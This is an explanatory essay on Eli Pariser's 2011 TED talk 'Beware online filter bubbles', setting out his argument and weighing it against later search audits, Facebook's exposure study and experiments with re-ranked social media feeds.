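# Eli Pariser's 2011 TED talk “Beware online filter bubbles” and its influence

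## What Pariser argued in the talk

Eli Pariser, an American political organiser, gave the nine-minute talk "Beware online 'filter bubbles'" in March 2011 at the annual conference of TED, a nonprofit that posts short filmed lectures online for free. The talk is about personalisation, which means using data about a user to select or order the content that user sees. Pariser argued that search engines and news feeds were doing this invisibly and were hiding things people needed to see. Google's founders were in the room when he asked the companies responsible to change how their software chose content.

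Pariser joined MoveOn, a progressive group that organises and raises money by email, in 2001. He became its executive director in 2004, according to *Eli Pariser*, a profile by New America, a think tank where he was later a fellow. By the time of the talk he was president of MoveOn's board, and his book *The Filter Bubble* was due out on 12 May.

TED (2011) expected more than 1,350 people at that year's conference in Long Beach, California. Chris Anderson, who ran the conference, introduced Pariser by asking the audience to imagine that each of them had come to a personalised TED, with the boring and uncomfortable parts removed. In *The Danger Of Personalization*, a MediaPost columnist remembered recoiling at the thought, along with everyone seated nearby. A MoveOn email to members, *What Google and Facebook are hiding* (2011), described a nervous speaker, executives from Google, Facebook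 and Microsoft in the audience, and a standing ovation. MoveOn was not a neutral source. Its email also says Pariser called out Bill Gates by name, but in the published transcript he calls out only "Larry and Sergey", Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

Pariser had given the talk by 3 March 2011, when The Marginalian's *TED 2011* (2011), a blog's diary of the conference, quoted it. Some accounts wrongly date it to May. The video came later. UNAOC's *Eli Pariser's TEDTalk "Beware online 'filter bubbles'"* (2011), an entry in a United Nations directory of teaching materials, links to a TED blog post about the talk from 4 May, eight days before the book came out.

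Pariser was already using the term "filter bubble" before the talk. In Lynn Parramore's interview *Eli Pariser on the future of the Internet* (2010), which the online magazine Salon published that October, he defined it as a "personal ecosystem of information" that algorithms had fitted to "who they think you are". Later that month he spoke at Harvard, where he said that the web had not eliminated intermediaries and was only moving from human ones to algorithmic ones, as Sims (2010) reported in *MoveOn's Eli Pariser questions ethics of algorithmic news filters*. The TED talk was a short, polished version of a case he had been making for about five months.

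### From a squirrel to the newspapers of 1915

Pariser opened *Beware online "filter bubbles"* with a remark by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder. When a journalist asked why the news feed was so important, Zuckerberg answered that a dying squirrel in the front yard "may be more relevant to your interests right now" than deaths in Africa. Relevance here means how well an item is predicted to match a user's interests, which companies usually estimate from clicks and similar behaviour. Pariser wanted the audience to think about what a web built on that standard would look like. As a child in rural Maine, he had instead expected the internet to connect him to the world and be good for democracy.

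Pariser then described a change in his Facebook feed. He was a progressive who made a point of befriending conservatives and liked to see what they linked to, but one day he noticed that they had disappeared from the feed. Facebook had been recording which links he clicked, and he clicked more often on those from liberal friends. "Without consulting me about it, it had edited them out," he said. The change was probably more gradual than that suggests. Zuckerman (2011), in *Eli Pariser talks about The Filter Bubble*, described conservative friends' stories thinning out over time under EdgeRank, Facebook's ranking algorithm.

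Pariser said Google was doing the same kind of editing. An engineer had told him that it used 57 signals, including location, browser and type of computer, to tailor results even for people who were logged out. As a result, he said, there was "no standard Google anymore", and people could not easily see how their results differed from anyone else's. A couple of weeks before the conference, he had asked friends to search for "Egypt" and send him screenshots. The protests then under way in Egypt were the biggest story of the day and filled Scott's first page of results, but did not appear on Daniel's. In the Salon interview, Pariser described a search for "BP" that gave one friend investment links and another links about the oil spill. These anecdotes do not show how common the effect was, and researchers later tested both platforms.

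In the TED talk, Pariser said he first noticed the problem on Facebook. In *The Filter Bubble*, a Marginalian interview from the day his book appeared, he instead traced the idea to a Google blog post announcing that search was now personalised for everyone, a change Google had made in December 2009. The post prompted him to compare search results with a friend.

Pariser then extended his argument from two companies to the whole web. He said Yahoo News was already personalised, and the Huffington Post, the Washington Post and the New York Times were "flirting with" it. He called the combined effect of these filters a filter bubble, "your own personal, unique universe of information that you live in online". Its contents depend on who users are and what they do, but users do not decide what gets in and, more importantly for Pariser, do not see what the filters leave out.

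Pariser's next example came from Netflix, which was still posting DVDs to subscribers, who kept a queue of films they wanted. Researchers there had noticed that some titles, such as *Iron Man*, went out right away, while others, such as the documentary *Waiting for Superman*, stayed in the queue for a very long time. Pariser read this as a struggle between "our future aspirational selves" and "our more impulsive present selves". People want to have watched *Rashomon*, but tonight they want to watch *Ace Ventura* for the fourth time. A good editor serves both wishes, with "a little bit of Justin Bieber and a little bit of Afghanistan". A filter based mainly on what people click first reflects the impulsive wish and largely misses the other. The example gives a reason to distrust clicks as a measure of what people want, but it isn't evidence that software was hiding anything, because subscribers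 filled the queues themselves. In a later broadcast, Democracy Now!'s *Eli Pariser on the Filter Bubble*, he said the aspirational self wants "to be a good citizen", which implies that users, on reflection, want civic news for themselves, and not only that others think it would do them good.

Pariser argued that control over which information reaches the public was passing from human gatekeepers, such as newspaper and broadcast editors, to algorithms that lacked the editors' "embedded ethics". He rejected the usual story that the internet had simply removed the gatekeepers. He compared the web to newspapers in 1915, which he said did not worry much about their civic responsibilities. Journalistic ethics developed after people noticed that a democracy needs citizens who get a good flow of information, and that newspapers were filtering it.

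The comparison is simpler than the one Pariser had given Parramore five months earlier. He said then that newspapers could afford a sense of civics "because they were making so much money", so the New York Times could put Afghanistan on its front page whether or not the story drew the most readers. If that is right, the precedent depended on profits as well as an awakening of conscience. At TED he appealed only to the companies. He left out the role of newspaper profits and his view that some problems, such as control over how websites use personal data, would probably need government action.

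### What Pariser asked for

The closing appeal went to the people present from Facebook and Google. Pariser asked them

- to make sure that their algorithms had encoded in them "a sense of the public life, a sense of civic responsibility";
- to make the algorithms "transparent enough that we can see what the rules are" for getting through the filters;
- to give users "some control so that we can decide what gets through and what doesn't".

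A little earlier, Pariser had said that civically responsible algorithms should not be "just keyed to relevance" but should also show people things that are "uncomfortable or challenging or important", and other points of view. Importance here means an item's value to the user as a citizen, whether or not the user is likely to click on it. Pariser did not say how a computer would measure it. A Mashable report from the time, which survives as The Sphere News' *Is the Personalization of the Web Making Us Dumber?* (2011), lists relevance, importance, comfort, challenge and point of view as the filters he had in mind for users.

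Pariser did not ask anyone to stop personalising. He had told Parramore that he did not think a return to an unfiltered web was possible, given how much information there was. The nine-minute talk was too short to address the harder question of what meeting his requests would take in practice.

### How a mild preference can empty a feed

Pariser liked reading conservatives but clicked on their posts somewhat less than on liberals', and they disappeared from his feed. He did not explain on stage how a small difference in clicks could have this effect, but the mechanism is simple. A click-based ranker uses a record of the user's past clicks to estimate how likely the user is to click on each new post. It then fills the screen with the posts that have the highest estimates, so posts with slightly lower estimates may not appear at all.

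In an invented example, ten posts from a user's liberal friends and ten from conservative friends compete for ten places in a feed. The ranker predicts that the user will click on 12% of the liberal posts and 8% of the conservative ones. This is a mild preference, with conservative posts clicked two-thirds as often as liberal ones, but sorting by predicted click rate gives all ten places to the liberal posts.

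Adding up the predicted click rates gives the number of clicks to expect from a screen, which shows what the company gains by sorting this way.

| How the ten places go | Liberal posts | Conservative posts | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Shares in proportion to click rates | 6 | 4 | 1.04 |
| Highest click rate first | 10 | 0 | 1.20 |

Sorting by click rate produces 0.2 more clicks per screen than giving each side equal space, but it removes every conservative post. A user who saw all twenty posts would give 40% of their clicks to the conservative ones. The feed would be the same even if the click rates were 0.101 and 0.099, because sorting uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gap between them.

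Once conservative posts disappear from the screen, the user cannot click on any. A system that only counts clicks will treat the lack of clicks as lost interest and lower the estimate of 0.08 further. A better system divides clicks by the number of times the user saw such posts, so the estimate stays the same, but the user still has no way to raise it. All of this can happen without anyone at the company having a view about conservatives.

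The example is simpler than a real feed, where predictions differ from post to post. A conservative friend's wedding photographs might score 0.30 and appear at the top. How far the user scrolls also matters, since someone who looks through all twenty posts will still find the conservative ones in places eleven to twenty. The example shows that a small difference in clicking can make the conservative posts disappear completely, but how often this happens depends on how widely the scores vary and how far down people read.

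### An old worry in a new form

Long before 2011, people worried about media that confirmed what their audiences already believed. An echo chamber is a group in which people mostly hear views they already share, largely because they chose their sources and the people around them. In the 1990s, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT used the phrase "Daily Me" for a newspaper tailored to a single reader. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took up the phrase in *Republic.com* (2001) to warn that citizens who could pick only the topics and opinions they liked might lose the common ground that democracy needs.

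In both of these, the reader does the choosing. In his slides for a London lecture that June, *The Filter Bubble* (Pariser and Kemerling, 2011), Pariser described what was new in three words: "unique", "invisible" and "passive". Each person has a separate bubble, cannot see its edges and never asked for it. "Passive" needs some qualification, since the filters work from the user's own clicks. But Pariser objected that the software treated a click on a friend's link as a request to see less of everybody else, which the user had not made.

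The talk combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. One is that the filtering is invisible. This claim is about what users know, and it could be true even if the filters changed very little of what they saw. Pariser still stressed it ten years later, when he told The Markup in *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021) that people have always lived in their own information universes but used to have some idea of how far they were from the average, a reference point that personalisation removes.

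Another claim is that filtering narrows what people see. Testing it requires comparing what reaches users with what would have reached them without filtering. Pariser's examples show two kinds of narrowing, which he did not separate. On Facebook he lost cross-cutting content, meaning political content from the opposing side. Daniel's search results lacked a major news event, which is a gap in subject matter with no obvious connection to left and right. Even a feed balanced between the parties could have such a gap, for example by including no news about Afghanistan.

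Pariser's last claim is that the narrowing harms democracy. He gave no direct evidence for this, only the principle that citizens need a good flow of information and the parallel with 1915. The claim also depends on the assumption that people who see more of the other side come to understand it better, which he later doubted. He told The Markup it was "a bit of a naive or a simplistic view" to suppose that watching more Fox News would make a liberal like him more sympathetic to conservatives. He said the liberal often sees the most inflammatory thing on Fox and thinks even less of the people who watch it.

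## Whether the talk's evidence holds up

### Why two screenshots cannot show personalisation

Pariser's screenshots of the search for "Egypt" showed that two friends got different results, but not why. Google constantly updates its index of the web, and its data centres do not all get the updates at once, so the same query can give different results a few minutes apart, or at the same moment from two machines. Google also alters some users' results in trials to see what they click. These differences do not depend on who is searching. Results also vary with the user's location, but showing local shops to someone in Boston hardly threatens democracy.

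Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, found another cause of differing results. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then immediately for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", Google added results about the chain in Hawaii. The effect disappeared if they waited more than ten minutes between searches. Daniel's page could have lacked the protests because of something he had looked up just before, but there is now no way to check.

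Researchers account for noise by adding a duplicate of one of the accounts they are comparing. Any difference between the two identical accounts must be noise. In a hypothetical example, two identical accounts and a real user's account run the same 100 searches at the same moment. Each search returns ten results, which gives 1,000 positions to compare.

- The twins' results differ in 150 positions, or 15%.
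- The real user's results differ from a twin's in 270 positions, or 27%.
- Subtracting the noise leaves 12 percentage points that personalisation can explain.

Comparing only the two unlike accounts, as Pariser did, would have given 27%, more than double the right answer. The subtraction works only as an average over many searches, so it cannot show which links Google personalised. It also cannot be done for a single query without a twin account.

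### What audits of search found

In June 2011 the journalist Jacob Weisberg repeated Pariser's experiment for Slate. He asked five people, from a Republican on Wall Street to a self-described "quasi-socialist", to search for "John Boehner", "Barney Frank", "Ryan Plan" and "Obamacare". Their results were nearly the same, and the small differences did not match their politics. When they searched for Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, all five got the same site hostile to him in fifth place. Google told Weisberg that it had algorithms to "limit personalization and promote variety". Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, told him that the effects of personalization had been "light" in his experience.

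Weisberg had no control accounts either, but he needed them less. Noise seldom makes pages match, so near-identical pages are decent evidence that there was little personalisation in those searches, though his test covered only five people and four queries. Weisberg also disclosed that he had been "peripherally involved" in a personalised news service launched by Slate's owner.

Hannák and colleagues ran the first large test in late 2012 and early 2013, and first published their paper in 2013. They paid 200 American Google users to run 80 searches through the researchers' server. Each time a user searched, two fresh accounts sent the same query at the same moment. The fresh accounts' results sometimes differed from each other, but the user's result at a given position on the page differed from a fresh account's 11.7 percentage points more often. On Microsoft's Bing, with 100 users, the figure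 was 15.8 points. The top results varied less than those lower down.

Most of Google's personalisation was based on location. Chain stores such as Gap and Home Depot topped the list of most personalised queries, although "greece" and "human rights" were on it too. Hannák and colleagues then created accounts that differed in one respect at a time and ran 120 queries a day from them for 30 days. Only location and being logged in made a measurable difference. Browser and operating system did not, though Pariser's engineer had named the browser and type of computer as signals. Search and browsing histories built to suggest a certain age, income or ethnicity also made no measurable difference.

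Those histories contained far less data than Google had collected on real people over the years, and the server setup disabled some kinds of personalisation for the real users, so 11.7 points is a lower bound. The figure also describes Google as it was in 2012.

*Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* revived the argument in 2018. It reported a test of Google by DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that advertises that it doesn't track users. On a Sunday evening in June, volunteers across the United States searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at the same time. Even when logged out and in private browsing mode, 52 of the 76 people on desktop computers saw a page of results for "gun control" that nobody else saw, and 70 did for "vaccinations". DuckDuckGo attributed these differences to the filter bubble.

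Google objected that the test treated every difference as personalisation. A spokesperson told Search Engine Journal that the test did not seem to have controlled properly for time and location. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable, Google also named language, device and lagging data centres as causes of the differences, and said that personalisation was light and infrequent. Both companies had an obvious interest in what they claimed. But DuckDuckGo used no twin accounts, and it counted the same links in a different order as a different page.

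One of DuckDuckGo's own comparisons also raises doubts about its conclusion. For "gun control", switching between private and normal mode changed a person's results by about 1.0 steps on average, while two random people's private results were 2.9 steps apart. DuckDuckGo inferred that Google recognised people even in private mode. The test cannot distinguish this from an equally possible explanation, that the differences between people had little to do with their personal data and so hiding the data would not remove them.

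Later researchers looked specifically for political sorting. *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024), a study of how people search for political information, describes two of their audits. In one, from just after Donald Trump's first inauguration, being a Democrat or a Republican did not lead to more personalisation. In the other, Google returned similar results even when the queries leaned left or right.

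The best evidence comes from Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. They used a browser extension to record what a total of 1,021 volunteers saw and did around the American elections of 2018 and 2020. They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did, and compared the average score for strong Republicans with the average for strong Democrats.

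| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the Google results they saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked on from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The partisan gap in 2020 search results was about as wide as the gap between the Washington Post and the New York Times. People's clicks were more partisan than their results, and the rest of their browsing was more partisan still. Google showed people a more mixed set of sources than they went on to choose, which is close to the reverse of what Pariser described. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) similarly found that news sites' audiences were more politically mixed among visitors who came through Google than among those who did not.

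Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, showed how people can get narrow results without personalisation, because their beliefs shape the words they type and search engines return results that closely match those words. Asking users to correct for this had little effect, but giving them broader results encouraged them to update their beliefs.

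*Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025) found that search results for queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict varied more than earlier audits would suggest, and more than results for neutral queries such as "how to tie a tie". The study used automated browsers to search Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo from Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. Location accounted for much of the variation, but browsing history also mattered, including on Google and DuckDuckGo, which both say they don't use it in this way. The finding that search personalisation is light may therefore not hold for every subject, especially a war that countries see very differently.

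### Facebook's test of its own feed

Outsiders could audit Google because anyone can type in a query. A Facebook feed depends on a user's friends, and only Facebook could compare what those friends posted with what the feed showed. In May 2015 three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, published that comparison in the journal Science as *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. They studied 10.1 million active American users who gave their political leaning on their profiles, and about 226,000 links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, over six months from July 2014. A link counted as conservative if mostly conservatives shared it, regardless of the article's content.

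*Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), the team's plain-language account, gives the share of hard news that was cross-cutting at each stage.

| Hard news links | Cross-cutting, for liberals | Cross-cutting, for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| From random Facebook users | 45% | 40% |
| From the user's own friends | 23% | 34% |
| On screen in the user's feed | 22% | 33% |
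| Clicked by the user | 20% | 29% |

Friendship did most of the narrowing, especially for liberals. Ranking took off about one percentage point. The paper reports the same effect as a ratio, which sounds larger: a liberal was 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting link that a friend had shared than a link from their own side, and a conservative 5% less likely. For clicks, the corresponding figures were 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives. (A summary that Science printed with the article gives 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks, which do not match the paper.)

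These numbers fall far short of the disappearance of conservative friends that Pariser described. Among people whose friends had shared at least one story from each side, 96% saw at least one cross-cutting story in their feed. Sorting by predicted clicks can remove one side from a feed, but in 2014 it did not do so for the typical politically minded user. Individual cases like Pariser's could still occur despite these averages, and his came from an earlier version of the feed.

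The paper concluded that individual choices limited cross-cutting exposure more than algorithms did, and critics disputed both the sample and the conclusion. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, pointed out that only 9% of adult American users gave a political affiliation, and that the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those. About 4% of users were therefore eligible, before the study excluded people who logged in too rarely. People who announce their politics probably read political news differently from people who don't. The Facebook team answered in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that the sample was 25% of active American adults. The two sides seem to have used different denominators, since the sample of 10.1 million is 25% of about 40 million people and 4% of about 250 million. The team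 agreed that its data could not describe users without strong opinions.

Christian Sandvig argues in Social Media Collective's *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (2015) that users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered, and the algorithm filters according to what users chose before. This objection would apply to any sample. Asking which matters more is like asking whether smoking is less dangerous than coal mining in a study of miners who smoke. I find no answer to this in the Facebook study, which measures the two steps in sequence at one point in time and cannot show how much each had shaped the other.

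Pariser replied on the day the study came out, in an article that Gizmodo Australia republished. He called the study "good science", though nobody outside Facebook could reproduce it, and conceded that the effect was "smaller than I'd have guessed". He pointed out that the study's main conclusion did not hold for liberals, whose feeds lost more to ranking (8%) than to their own clicking (6%).

Pariser was also concerned that feeds would push down important news of any political colour. The study found that people clicked on 7% of the hard news links in their feeds, which he misread as meaning that only 7% of what they clicked on was hard news. The study did not test whether ranking favoured celebrity news over news about Afghanistan, so it neither supported nor weakened that half of his argument.

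In 2023, Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, working with Facebook's parent company Meta, reopened the question with a much larger analysis of the political news available to 208 million American users around the 2020 election. They reported that liberal and conservative audiences differed more in what they saw than in what their friends and other sources had posted. Messing, by then a critic of the claim, argues in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that this result comes from scoring whole websites. A site such as YouTube carries videos from both sides, and a single score for it hides which ones each side sees. He sees little evidence that ranking adds to segregation.

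### What counts as a filter bubble

Some of the disagreement is about what "filter bubble" means. Pariser's phrase "unique universe of information" doesn't specify how narrow a feed must be to qualify. In a 2022 review, Lien Michiels and colleagues proposed a measurable definition: a decrease over time in the diversity of what a system recommends to a user. Researchers can measure the diversity of topics, sources or political viewpoints, as long as they say which.

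By this definition, a feed that drops from forty topics to thirty is a filter bubble, even if the user still sees plenty, but a feed that was always narrow is not. Testing for one requires data on how the same users' feeds change over months, which neither the screenshots nor the 2015 Facebook study provides. The definition also leaves out the invisibility of the filtering, which Pariser cared about most.

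These differences help explain why reviews reach opposite conclusions. In *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023) found evidence that filter bubbles exist, but they drew on research about shopping and films as well as news. A system that keeps recommending the same sort of film may well narrow what people watch, but that is weak evidence about their politics.

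Axel Bruns, a media scholar in Australia, argued in his 2019 book *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* that the idea was too vague to test and that most evidence went against it. Partisans often know the other side's arguments well and reject them. Bruns thinks blaming technology for keeping people apart distracts from the harder problem of why they are hostile when they do meet.

Peter Dahlgren, a Swedish media researcher, made the related argument in 2021 that people who look for news they agree with do not necessarily avoid news they disagree with, and that a change in one person's feed need not add up to a change in society. He also saw a paradox in the theory, which treats people as active when they choose what to click and as passive once an algorithm responds. Pariser could fairly answer that users choose what to click without knowing how else their choices will be used, but he has a weaker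 answer to Dahlgren's point about society.

### Experiments on harm

Researchers have to change people's feeds to find out whether narrow feeds change their politics. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues ran such an experiment with Meta during the 2020 election and published it in Nature in 2023. For three months, they cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Such content made up 54% of what the control group saw and 36% of what the treated group saw. The treated group also saw more content from the other political side.

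The change did not measurably affect any of the eight attitudes the team had chosen in advance, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of more than about 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues tested the opposite change by making recommendations more slanted. They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos on policy questions such as gun control and the minimum wage, and gave participants either balanced or slanted recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they found no consistent evidence that the slanted recommendations shifted policy views. They argued that the burden of proof now lies with those who say that algorithms polarise people, but acknowledged that the exposure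 was short and that experiments of a feasible size can miss small effects.

A 2019 experiment around an Argentine presidential debate, published in 2026, complicates the usual remedy of contact with the other side. Among Twitter users in politically segregated networks, encouraging such contact increased polarisation, as did taking them off Twitter for a while. Users in mixed networks hardly responded to either. These results fit Pariser's later doubt that more Fox News would make a liberal more sympathetic to conservatives.

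Defenders of the filter bubble theory reply that such experiments are too short and change too little. An effect of 0.01 standard deviations a month would reach only 0.03 in three months, far too small for Nyhan's team to detect, but 1.2 in ten years if it kept adding up. Experiments on individuals also miss anything that affects everyone at once. If politicians write angrier posts because those posts rank higher, this affects both the treated and control groups, so comparing them will show no difference.

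Both points are sound and limit what the null results can prove, but neither is evidence of harm. Nobody has shown that the small effects exist or that they accumulate, and one could defend almost any claim about the media with the same argument. The experiments also mainly measured attitudes, while Pariser worried at TED that citizens would miss things they needed to know. Researchers have tested that harm much less.

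### Whether users can tell

Pariser's claim that the filtering is invisible has held up best. In a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, 25 of 40 Facebook users did not know that the site filtered their feed. Some had assumed that friends whose posts they never saw had stopped posting or were avoiding them. The 40 users were not a representative sample, and more people have probably heard of feed algorithms since. But Pariser's complaint was that users don't see what a filter removes, and knowing that the filter exists doesn't change that.

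The search audits support Pariser's claim that users cannot see what personalisation removes, even though they contradict him on narrowing. Hannák and colleagues needed hundreds of paid volunteers and matched control accounts to work out what Google was personalising, because search engines did not normally label it. The audit of Israel-Palestine searches showed that reading the companies' policies would not have been enough either. Daniel had no way to know that the protests were missing from his page, whatever the reason. Pariser was also literally right that there was "no standard Google", although much of the variation came from noise and location.

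## What the talk asked platforms to do, and what that takes

Pariser asked platforms for civic responsibility, transparency and user control. Each requires someone to build a system and someone to decide how it should work. Researchers have since tried versions of all three on real feeds.

### Putting importance into the score

A ranking algorithm sorts posts by a number, so civic responsibility has to enter that number somehow. The simplest way is to add a term to the click-based score:

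score = predicted click rate + *w* × importance

Importance is a rating from 0 to 1, and the weight *w* sets how much the rating counts relative to clicks. In the earlier invented example, ten liberal posts with a click rate of 0.12 filled all ten places, leaving out ten conservative posts with a click rate of 0.08. Suppose someone now rates three of the conservative posts 1, perhaps because they report on a coming election, and every other post 0. If *w* is 0.05, those three posts score 0.13 and go to the top, but if *w* is 0.03, they score 0.11 and stay out.

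| Posts rated 1 | *w* | Their score | The ten places | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conservative posts | 0.03 | 0.11 | 10 liberal | 1.20 |
| Three conservative posts | 0.05 | 0.13 | 7 liberal, 3 conservative | 1.08 |
| All ten conservative posts | 0.05 | 0.13 | 10 conservative | 0.80 |

At a weight of 0.05, the company will give up as much as 0.05 of an expected click to show a post rated 1 in place of a post rated 0. Each swap here loses 0.04 of an expected click, so the company makes it at any weight above 0.04. The last row shows that sorting is still all-or-nothing, and that a generous rater can remove all the liberals from the feed, as sorting by clicks did with conservatives.

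A report on Afghanistan with a click rate of 0.03 would need a weight above 0.09 to get in, more than twice what the election posts needed. The important stories that people are least inclined to click on, the ones Pariser worried about most, therefore need the largest weight to appear. A company could also adopt the formula, set *w* at 0.03 and announce that its algorithm now had a sense of public life, without changing this feed. Someone still has to make the value judgment by choosing the ratings and the weight.

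### Where the ratings could come from

Pariser told The Marginalian that editors exist mainly to broaden people's interests and knowledge. That makes them the obvious people to rate posts. They cannot read every post, so in practice they would rate news outlets, and software would give each post its outlet's rating. A respected newspaper's celebrity gossip would then get the same rating as its war reporting.

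Platforms could also ask users what they want to see. Some already survey people about whether a post was worth their time and train models to predict everyone else's answers, as El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bonsai*. Survey answers come closer to the "aspirational selves" of Pariser's Netflix example than clicks do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified hostile political posts, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but risked showing them more posts that they already agreed with.

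Another option is to reward posts that people on opposing sides both value. One party would struggle to control such a rating. But an accurate, urgent story that embarrasses one party might score badly, so the rating measures agreement between the sides more than importance.

### Trials of re-ranked feeds

Researchers can now test such ideas without a company's permission, using a browser extension that reorders a feed before it reaches the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X, formerly Twitter, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, an early version of a study that *Science* published in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the software treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

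The trial lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension altered their feeds for the last seven days. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other it added hostile posts, and participants felt 2.48 degrees colder than the control group. Neither change measurably affected how often people reposted or liked posts, or how long they spent on X.

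The effects were small and uncertain; the 95% confidence interval for the warming was 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Still, Nyhan's team had found no effect on attitudes from showing people less from like-minded sources for three months. A post's content may matter more than its source's political side, although the two trials also differed in platform and year. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how much hostility people saw, and did not test adding news that citizens need.

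Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) came closer to Pariser's request in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 American election, they tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranker, Add News, inserted stories on topics the user followed from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, which were chosen using outside experts' ratings. News could make up as much as 15% of the feed. Another, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would value.

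Across all five rankers, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Add News reduced the study's polarisation index by 0.044 standard deviations, while Diverse Approval had no statistically significant effect. Add News was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news but did not measurably do so, which counts against the idea that putting stories about Afghanistan in the feed will produce informed citizens. Its users also reported worse experiences on the platforms. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the trial probably understates what a platform could achieve.

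The commercial cost was small. The five rankers together cut use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes.

### Who should decide what citizens need to see

Many people who dislike feeds ranked by clicks would still object to Facebook rating the importance of news. A handful of companies would decide what citizens ought to know. An owner with political ambitions could promote a cause and justify it as a civic duty, and users could not vote that owner out.

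The usual reply is that any ranking involves a choice. Setting *w* to zero means that only clicks count, and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Stafford writes in *Another algorithm is possible* that "nothing is inevitable about how these platforms work". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media, a slant no user had asked for.

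William Brady of Northwestern University tried to avoid judging content. His team built three feeds for 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms, and ran them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, the feed that ranked by engagement amplified moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). A third feed reduced the visibility of the accounts that posted most, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those on the engagement feed.

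In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, Brady said the team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". But the third feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, so someone had to define "toxic" and "constructive".

The reply therefore works against anyone who thinks a platform can be neutral, but it does not show that companies should have more discretion than they have now. A click at least comes from the user, whereas someone else decides how important a story is. The objection is weaker if outsiders supply the importance ratings and the company publishes how much weight it gives them, because people can then see the judgment and dispute it.

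### What happened to the newspapers of 1915

Pariser hoped the companies would accept this responsibility because newspapers once had. American journalism did develop formal ethics around the time he named, though the change had begun earlier. The University of Missouri opened a journalism school in 1908, and Kansas editors adopted a code of ethics in 1910. After government propaganda during the First World War had damaged trust in the news, Walter Lippmann argued in *Liberty and the News* (1920) that democracy could not work without reliable reporting. The American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a national code, the Canons of Journalism, in 1923.

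The canons had no means of enforcement. In 1924 a Senate inquiry heard that Frederick Bonfils, a publisher of the Denver Post, had profited from a deal with an oil man whom his paper had been attacking. The society debated whether to discipline him but eventually left compliance voluntary.

Newspapers also had a commercial incentive to be fair, which partly explains the precedent Pariser cited. A paper that lived on advertising wanted readers from both parties and printed the same front page for all of them, so a slanted page could drive away half the city. A personalised feed can please each half separately, so this incentive is much weaker for the companies he was addressing.

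Engineers face other pressures, but few encourage civic ranking. Reporters sign their stories and can take their reputation to another paper, while the public rarely knows who wrote a ranking algorithm. According to *Civic Information Architecture* (2026), an essay in Daedalus, influential platforms have retreated from fact-checking to reduce their political exposure. Public controversy gave these platforms a reason to make fewer editorial judgments.

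Lawsuits put stronger pressure on companies. In March 2026, Anika Collier Navaroli wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review about a new wave of cases that blame technology's harms on product design. These cases give companies a reason to remove features that hurt people, but it is harder to imagine a user suing because a feed left out news about Afghanistan.

### Four kinds of transparency

Companies can be open about ranking in several ways, which reveal very different things. The table applies each to the user whose feed stopped showing conservative posts.

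| What the company does | What the user learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses that it ranks posts | The feed is not in order of time | Everything about how it works |
| Publishes the main factors | Past clicks and importance ratings count | How much each one counts |
| Releases the code | The formula | The predictions for this user, which also depend on trained models and personal data |
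| Shows what it left out | Ten conservative posts did not make the feed | Possibly the reason |

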